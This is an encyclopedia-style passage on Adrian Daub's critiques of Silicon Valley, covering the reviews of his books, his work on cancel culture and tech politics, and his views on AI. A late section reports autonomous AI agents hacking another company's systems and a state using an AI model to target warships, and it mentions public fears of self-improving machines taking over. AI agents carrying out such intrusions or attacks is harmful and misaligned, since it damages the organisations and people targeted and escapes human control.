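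WNYC's radio commentary *From TED Talks To Taco Bell, Abuzz With Silicon Valley-Style 'Disruption'*ursued the history of "disruption" back through Schumpeter to Marx before Daub did, and noted that Taco Bell now employed a "Resident Disruptor." But Daub's version reached many more readers after the Guardian ran it as "The disruption con" on 24 September 2020, according to the date in the Clayman Institute's *Media Mentions*. The headline also called the buzzword "nonsense," which is blunter than the book's position that the industry's ideas are not wrong.

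The free-market Adam Smith Institute replied to the Guardian piece with *There's nothing quite so conservative as a lefty*. It doubted that literary scholarship was an obvious starting point for writing about the economy, but Daub mostly discusses how people use a word, which a literary scholar is well placed to do. His claims about what Uber did to wages and jobs do need an economist's evidence. The reply's title also implies that Daub simply wants to keep things as they are, and his example of Blockbuster is a fair answer to that.

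### What reviewers made of the book

The most prominent review, by Virginia Heffernan in the *New York Times Book Review*, was also one of the warmest. She compared Daub's view of the Valley to Tocqueville's of America and wrote that under his examination its founding concepts "fall apart." Macmillan selected these extracts, but the newspaper also named the book an Editors' Choice, according to FSG Originals' *What Tech Calls Thinking* (2020). Shelf Awareness' *What Tech Calls Thinking* (2020) agreed with Daub that much of what passes for genius in tech is a set of platitudes, repeated by people with financial safety nets and close-knit friends.

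In 1995 the British writers Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued in their essay "The Californian Ideology" that Silicon Valley combined New Left ideals, Rand's faith in markets and McLuhan's theory of media. They also pointed out how much the internet owed to government money. Daub discusses some of the same ideas but never mentions them, which is an awkward omission in a book about forgotten origins. In his defense, their argument had become common knowledge by 2020, and they could not have written about Uber, Yelp or the cult of failure. Still, he could easily have acknowledged them in a sentence.

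City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, made a similar complaint about Heidegger. Its reviewer enjoyed some of the mockery but found it odd that Daub, who is so concerned with where ideas come from, cites Heidegger approvingly without mentioning that he was a Nazi. The title is only a joke, and the case against disruption doesn't depend on Heidegger's authority. But Daub is hard on tech people who admire Rand, and as a historian of German thought he knew more about Heidegger's politics than most of his readers did.

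The same reviewer accused Daub of not looking at the real Silicon Valley. Daub had joked about investors backing "white boys from the same Stanford frat," and the reviewer replied that white employees made up 41 percent of the staff at Facebook in 2020 and 34.7 percent at Amazon. These figures are not enough to settle the matter, because Daub was writing about the founders whom investors choose to fund, and Amazon's total includes many warehouse workers. The reviewer's request for more reporting is harder to dismiss. Daub's former students guided him to his material, but readers of the book cannot judge what they told him.

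The software developer Tom MacWright found the book so frustrating that he did not finish it. He complained that Daub says tech people do not read these thinkers but also says the thinkers influenced them heavily. Both claims can be true, since people often pick up ideas secondhand, as Daub had already argued about Romantic ideas of marriage. In the tech book, he can show how some of the ideas spread. Thiel has explained Girard's influence on him in an interview, and anyone who reads profiles of founders will come across the myth of the dropout without having read Leary. It is much less clear how McLuhan's ideas spread, and MacWright is right that a resemblance does not prove an influence. The book is more convincing about what these ideas excuse than about how they reached California's executives.

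MacWright also defended David Kelley, a designer whom Daub mocks for saying that companies had "climbed Maslow's hierarchy a little bit." The psychologist Abraham Maslow ranked human needs from food and safety up to self-fulfillment. Daub cites the remark as an example of borrowed profundity. MacWright thought the reference made sense, and so did the left-wing reviewer in Dispatches' *Slipping Into Something More Comfortable*, who looked up the context. Kelley was describing a Prada store where customers could see each other by video while trying on clothes. The critics are right about this example, because company does rank above clothing in Maslow's scheme.

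The reviewer for Dispatches, a teacher and labor organizer, also had a larger objection, agreeing with most of Daub's criticisms but thinking he attacked the industry's foolish talk and neglected its economics. Social media companies favor platforms over content because advertisers pay for attention, whether or not anyone at the companies has read McLuhan. The book contains little about Wall Street, marketing or military contracts. A listener made much the same point to Daub on Philosophy Talk, writing that everything corporations say about the public good is public relations. Daub replied that for a long time this "was not taken to be obvious" about tech. Politicians, journalists and some tech workers believed these companies were different, while few people ever thought that of oil and tobacco companies, which want profits just as much.

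## Later books on cancel culture, tech's political power and AI

Between his two English-language books on the tech industry, Daub wrote one about cancel culture. Suhrkamp published it in German in 2022 as *Cancel Culture Transfer*, and Stanford University Press published the English version, *The Cancel Culture Panic*, in 2024. It examines the fear, voiced in newspapers, that people now lose their jobs and reputations for saying the wrong thing, particularly at universities. Daub calls this fear a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the evidence for a supposed threat to society.

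He also argues that the panic came from the United States. American conservatives had told alarming stories about "political correctness" on campus since around 1990, and newspapers abroad later retold similar stories to readers who could not easily check them. Centrist and left-leaning papers did this as well as conservative ones, and in some countries journalists gave the subject more attention than most American outlets did. Suhrkamp advertises the book with a parody of *The Communist Manifesto* in which the spectre haunting Europe is cancel culture.

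Part of Daub's evidence comes from text databases of newspapers' culture and opinion pages. The German press digest Perlentaucher includes examples of other writers using his findings. In January 2023, one reported that most cancel culture stories were anecdotes with little substance. That May, another concluded that the supposed cases were varied and less dramatic than their reputation, though still not harmless.

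This method is better at measuring alarm about cancel culture than the threat itself. An archive can show that editors kept returning to the same incidents, but it doesn't record the people who kept quiet for fear of trouble. To show that the alarm was out of proportion, Daub would also need some estimate of how often people suffer for their opinions. He had made a bolder claim in November 2021, when he told readers of a Swiss weekly that cancel culture did not exist, least of all in Europe. A month later he said more carefully that it did not exist in the way the journalist Bari Weiss described.

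Saathoff (2023), in *Mehr »filthy speech« wagen*, a review for the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, complained that Daub only described how people talk about cancel culture. Saathoff wanted him to criticize the culture wars too, including the people who fight them on the left. The review opens with Erika López Prater, an adjunct professor at Hamline University in Minnesota, who showed her art history class a fourteenth-century painting of the Prophet Muhammad. A student complained, and the university did not renew López Prater's contract. The case is evidence that such things happen, though one case does not refute a claim about proportion. A history of how newspapers discuss cancel culture also does little to help decide whether Hamline behaved badly.

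Daub has been more willing to condemn censorship by governments. In March 2025, when Trump moved against university teaching on diversity, equity and inclusion, Daub called it state-directed censorship and said it reminded him of Hungary and Russia.

### Gender in tech products

In *How Sexism Is Coded Into the Tech Industry*, published in The Nation in April 2021, Daub returns to Yelp, which pays the engineers who build the site but not the people who write its reviews. He argues that this seems fair only if everyone thinks of reviewing as less than work. Societies have long treated care work the same way, especially when women do it.

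An early Yelp employee, speaking anonymously, told Daub that the company's first marketing seemed designed to recruit women. The company rewarded its most active reviewers with events at spas and hair salons. The employee guessed that Yelp expected women to bring in more friends and to make a better "writing pool," a phrase that reminded Daub of the secretarial pool in a 1950s office.

He finds the same ranking inside the companies. Tech firms give the most prestige to solitary, difficult work on the product and the least to work with customers, colleagues or content. The sociologist Sharla Alegria found that women were less likely than men to be promoted. White women who were promoted often moved into jobs built on "people skills," and some women of color who had trained repeatedly as programmers ended up on help desks. Daub traces part of this ranking to McLuhan's preference for the medium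 over its content.

The essay is stronger on jobs than on products. Alegria and the other researchers he cites studied workplaces, whereas his case about Yelp's design depends heavily on one former employee's guess about the company's motives. Unpaid work for tech companies is also not always feminine or low in status, since volunteers, most of them men, write much of the open-source software these companies use, and other programmers admire them for it. That suggests companies take free labor wherever they can get it, and that ideas about gender affect how much credit people get for the work more than whether they are paid.

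### Dominating and governing

In *What Tech Calls Governing*, Daub asks what the tech industry's publicly visible billionaire founders and investors want from politics. The earlier book was also about this elite. The German edition appeared in March 2026 as *Was das Valley herrschen nennt*, and the English one followed in August. The German title is blunter, because *herrschen* means to rule or dominate, whereas the usual word for governing is *regieren*.

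Daub's argument depends on the difference between governing people and dominating them. He told Gazetteer SF that governing is reciprocal, because people may carry out an order gladly, grumble about it or subvert it, and whoever gave it has to deal with the result. Someone who dominates wants the order to take effect without any of this. Daub thinks the tech elite wants "control without responsibility," meaning that it wants to dominate people without having to govern them.

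He opens with the billboards along Highway 101 between San Francisco and San Jose. In *The Billboards of Silicon Valley*, an excerpt in the magazine *n+1*, Daub (2026) describes one that reads "Your AI agent needs a workflow engine." An ordinary American billboard advertises a hamburger or a geyser and names the exit. He cannot understand what this one demands, even after driving past it several times. Ten years ago, he says, he could at least imagine the customer. The passage is funny, but it is weak evidence of contempt for the public, because plenty of engineers and investors commute on the same highway and the advertiser may have been addressing them.

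The idea for the book came from two California campaigns. One was Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure on drivers for Uber and Lyft. The other was Six Californias, the venture capitalist Tim Draper's plan to split the state into six, with Silicon Valley as one of the new states. In 2014, Draper failed to collect enough valid signatures to put it on the ballot. Daub noticed that people who had always claimed to have no interest in government were trying to use its power. He wrote most of the book in 2025, while Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was cutting federal agencies and jobs.

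Daub connects this wish for control with masculinity. In his view, these men believe that power belongs to hard, physically imposing men, and privately suspect that they are not that type. He points to Musk's reposts of AI-generated pictures of himself as a hero. Similarly, he thinks Mark Zuckerberg spent heavily on the metaverse, a virtual world that people enter with a headset, partly to prove himself a genius after Sheryl Sandberg had made Facebook a more professional company. Daub's training as a literary scholar helps him interpret the pictures Musk shares, but he is guessing about what either man privately feels.

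### The pandemic as an example

In a passage on COVID-19 reprinted in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires*, Daub begins his case with solutionism, the habit of treating complex social problems as technical problems with easy fixes. In the spring of 2020, Palantir, the data company Peter Thiel co-founded, offered its infection-tracing software. The investor Shervin Pishevar announced a fleet of two hundred 3D printers to make masks and ventilators. Draper promoted a startup that he said had found the best drug for the disease, and Musk promised ventilators to California's hospitals.

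Daub reports that the printed masks apparently never appeared, the drug did not work, and the machines Musk sent were for treating sleep apnea. The last criticism is slightly unfair, because in March 2020 the Food and Drug Administration had allowed hospitals to use such devices for some patients with breathing trouble. Daub credits government experts and the pharmaceutical industry with ending the emergency. That is broadly right, although Moderna, which made one of the main vaccines, had started ten years earlier as a venture-funded company in Massachusetts.

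Many of the same people who were offering to rescue everyone were also looking for an escape, and some left for remote estates, particularly in New Zealand. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in April 2020 that "every Western institution was unprepared," and Daub complains that Andreessen seemed to exempt people like himself. Many in this group no longer went to an office but wanted other people to return to theirs. Daub concludes that they felt persecuted when they were treated like everyone else.

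His last example is Musk's fight to reopen the Tesla factory in Fremont. On 11 May 2020 Musk announced on Twitter that he was restarting production against county rules. He said he would be on the line with everyone else, and that if the authorities arrested anyone, it should be him. Daub sees an employer putting his workers at risk while posing as their protector. The tweet fits his formula well, because Musk claims responsibility in public and leaves most of the danger to others. But Daub exaggerates when he calls the episode "structurally indistinguishable" from how Trump governs in 2026. A factory owner who defies a county does not command the police or the army, and the county could still have taken Musk to court.

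### Who moved right

Andreessen has described a "vibe shift" to the right that reached even San Francisco and the tech industry. Daub answers that a few billionaires changed and the people around them mostly did not. He compares such a billionaire to the uncle in a family chat who becomes more extreme because everyone else disagrees with him. To test this, he looked at Trump's vote in San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties, which supply most of Silicon Valley's workforce. He told the podcast Straight White American Jesus that Trump's gains there between 2020 and 2024 were only "in the thousands," and that the biggest change was from voting Democratic to not voting.

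The official returns support Daub if one looks at the number of votes rather than vote share. Between 2020 and 2024, Trump's total rose from about 56,000 to 63,000 in San Francisco, stayed near 76,000 in San Mateo County and fell from about 215,000 to 211,000 in Santa Clara County. The Democratic total across the three counties fell by roughly 200,000. Because of that drop, Trump's share rose from about 13 to 16 percent in San Francisco, from 20 to 23 percent in San Mateo and from 25 to 28 percent in Santa Clara. His national share also rose by about three points, so the region moved about as far as the country did, though Kamala Harris still won at least two-thirds of the vote in all three counties.

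Neither count isolates the tech industry, because most voters in these counties work in something else and many engineers, as noncitizens, cannot vote. Daub has also been comparing precincts in wealthy towns such as Atherton and Woodside. He has found only a very small shift so far, but San Mateo County redrew its precincts between the two elections, and he had not finished the comparison as of May. Presidential votes also don't measure local discontent. In 2022 San Francisco's voters removed three school board members and the progressive district attorney, Chesa Boudin. For a while, at least on crime, other residents shared the billionaires' discontent. Daub says that friends of his, perfectly good liberals, supported removing Boudin.

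When Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, they cited the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, its plans for regulating AI and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. Daub mentions the regulation too, but he gives more weight to Andreessen's complaint that the administration had not respected him, and to resentment of employees who demanded changes after the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. The stated reasons are enough to explain the endorsement, because investors in crypto and AI have a financial interest in electing a candidate who promises to leave both alone.

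Daub himself offers an explanation of this kind for Zuckerberg. When Congress questioned Zuckerberg in 2018, Republicans complained that Facebook suppressed conservative opinions, and a change of policy could satisfy them. Democrats who wanted to enforce antitrust law threatened the company's existence. Daub mixes up some of the details. Zuckerberg was referring to Elizabeth Warren's 2019 plan to break up the largest tech companies when he spoke of an existential threat, and she had not questioned him at the hearings. Daub's reasoning still works, and it doesn't depend on a theory of masculinity.

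The praise for *What Tech Calls Governing* comes mostly from people who already agreed with Daub. Target's shop page for the book carries the publisher's selection of quotations, including one from Harald Staun in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, a newspaper Daub writes for. Staun found Daub's account of arrogance and immaturity plausible, and thought it explained why "such buffoons" had become so rich and powerful. The Austrian site brandaktuell.at called the book a sober plea for tying technological dominance to social responsibility. Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, whose own book on Musk Daub has discussed approvingly, also endorsed it. Suhrkamp's page for the book claims that the tech companies and their leaders "have become our de facto government," which is cruder than Daub's argument that they avoid the work a government has to do.

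### AI as hype and as doom

Daub declined to say what AI can and can't do, telling Gazetteer SF, "I'm a literature professor, I'm not a tech reporter." He wants to separate that question from what talk about AI allows people to think. Whether the software is good or bad, an executive who looks forward to automating a department has already decided how much its work is worth. Daub believes that many such executives hope to get rid of the office workers who insisted on staying home during the pandemic.

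In May 2026 Daub called AI a "more-or-less-okay plagiarism technology," then softened this to "probabilistic generation technology," and predicted that it would have very serious limitations. He complained that people keep excusing it as not quite ready. His example was a new financial assistant at Stanford that sometimes gives made-up answers about what staff may buy. The sales talk also reminded him of the metaverse, which the industry had presented as equally inevitable before the public lost interest.

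This low estimate was soon out of date. Barrett (2026) recounts in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that in July, swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. In *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, Hendrix (2026) notes an earlier attack by OpenAI agents and reports that Iran had used Anthropic's model to target American warships. An office assistant's mistakes about expenses are very weak evidence about systems like these. The metaverse is also a poor comparison, because it failed when people found it unpleasant and stopped using it, whereas the targets of a cyberattack can't opt out.

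Daub may still be right that investors are overvaluing AI. He calls it a hype cycle and "a boom, likely a bubble," though he allows that a hype cycle can have something real behind it. In the 1840s, investors in Britain's railways lost fortunes even though the technology worked. Daub expects companies to keep AI for some tasks and drop it for others once investors stop believing the "downright apocalyptic claims" on which he thinks the valuations rest.

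Daub's criticism of AI doomerism, a critical label for the view that AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, follows from his idea of governing. He says every technology enters society through decisions, such as governments licensing printing presses or someone choosing where the railway goes. He thinks that enthusiasts who promise AI will make some problem disappear and people who predict catastrophe both leave out those decisions and treat AI as a force of nature. He therefore warns critics of the industry against doom scenarios, which he thinks give up the most important point, that people can still regulate AI.

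Some chief executives do talk like this. Barrett, who also regards their warnings as a misdirection, complains that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic describe an existential danger as though they were only witnesses and somebody else should prevent it. But many people who fear extinction have sought regulation, though Daub accuses them of skipping politics. In 2023 thousands of researchers and others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and for a government moratorium if the companies refused. The next year, groups worried about catastrophic risk backed a California safety bill, SB 1047. Its opponents included the firm of Andreessen, one of the billionaires Daub criticizes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

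Fear of catastrophe does not require fatalism, either. Someone who believes that people might lose control of a very capable system can conclude that people should decide now whether to build it. Barrett saw ordinary voters reason in much this way in September at a meeting with their congresswoman in New Jersey, where they asked her about data centers and about machines that improve themselves and take over the world.

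Daub expects democracy to win in the end. In September he said that the tech elite had bet it could outrun American democracy, and that an election that brought the other party to power would leave that elite in a "deeply uncomfortable place." The midterms that November were an early test. In *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, Marwick (2026) reports that winning Democrats across the country campaigned against Big Tech, that Michigan's new senator had called for a federal agency to regulate the most advanced AI models, and that ballot measures to restrict data centers passed overwhelmingly. These results lend some support to Daub's expectation, but Marwick also lists the cost of living, tariffs and a war with Iran among voters' concerns, and Trump remained president.

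Some of Daub's confidence comes from the book he wrote next, *Project 1933: Fascism Then and Now*. In May he expected it to come out in late 2026 or early 2027. *Creeps and Their Contradictions*, Speaking Out of Place's page for a podcast about *What Tech Calls Governing*, also lists it as his next book. He considers the tech elite's outlook compatible with fascism because both assume a natural hierarchy with white men at the top. But he says the Nazis, in their first year in power, were good at drawing in people who were not yet convinced, often by asking them only to wait or to go along with one part of the program. He thinks Trump and his allies in tech keep shutting people out instead.
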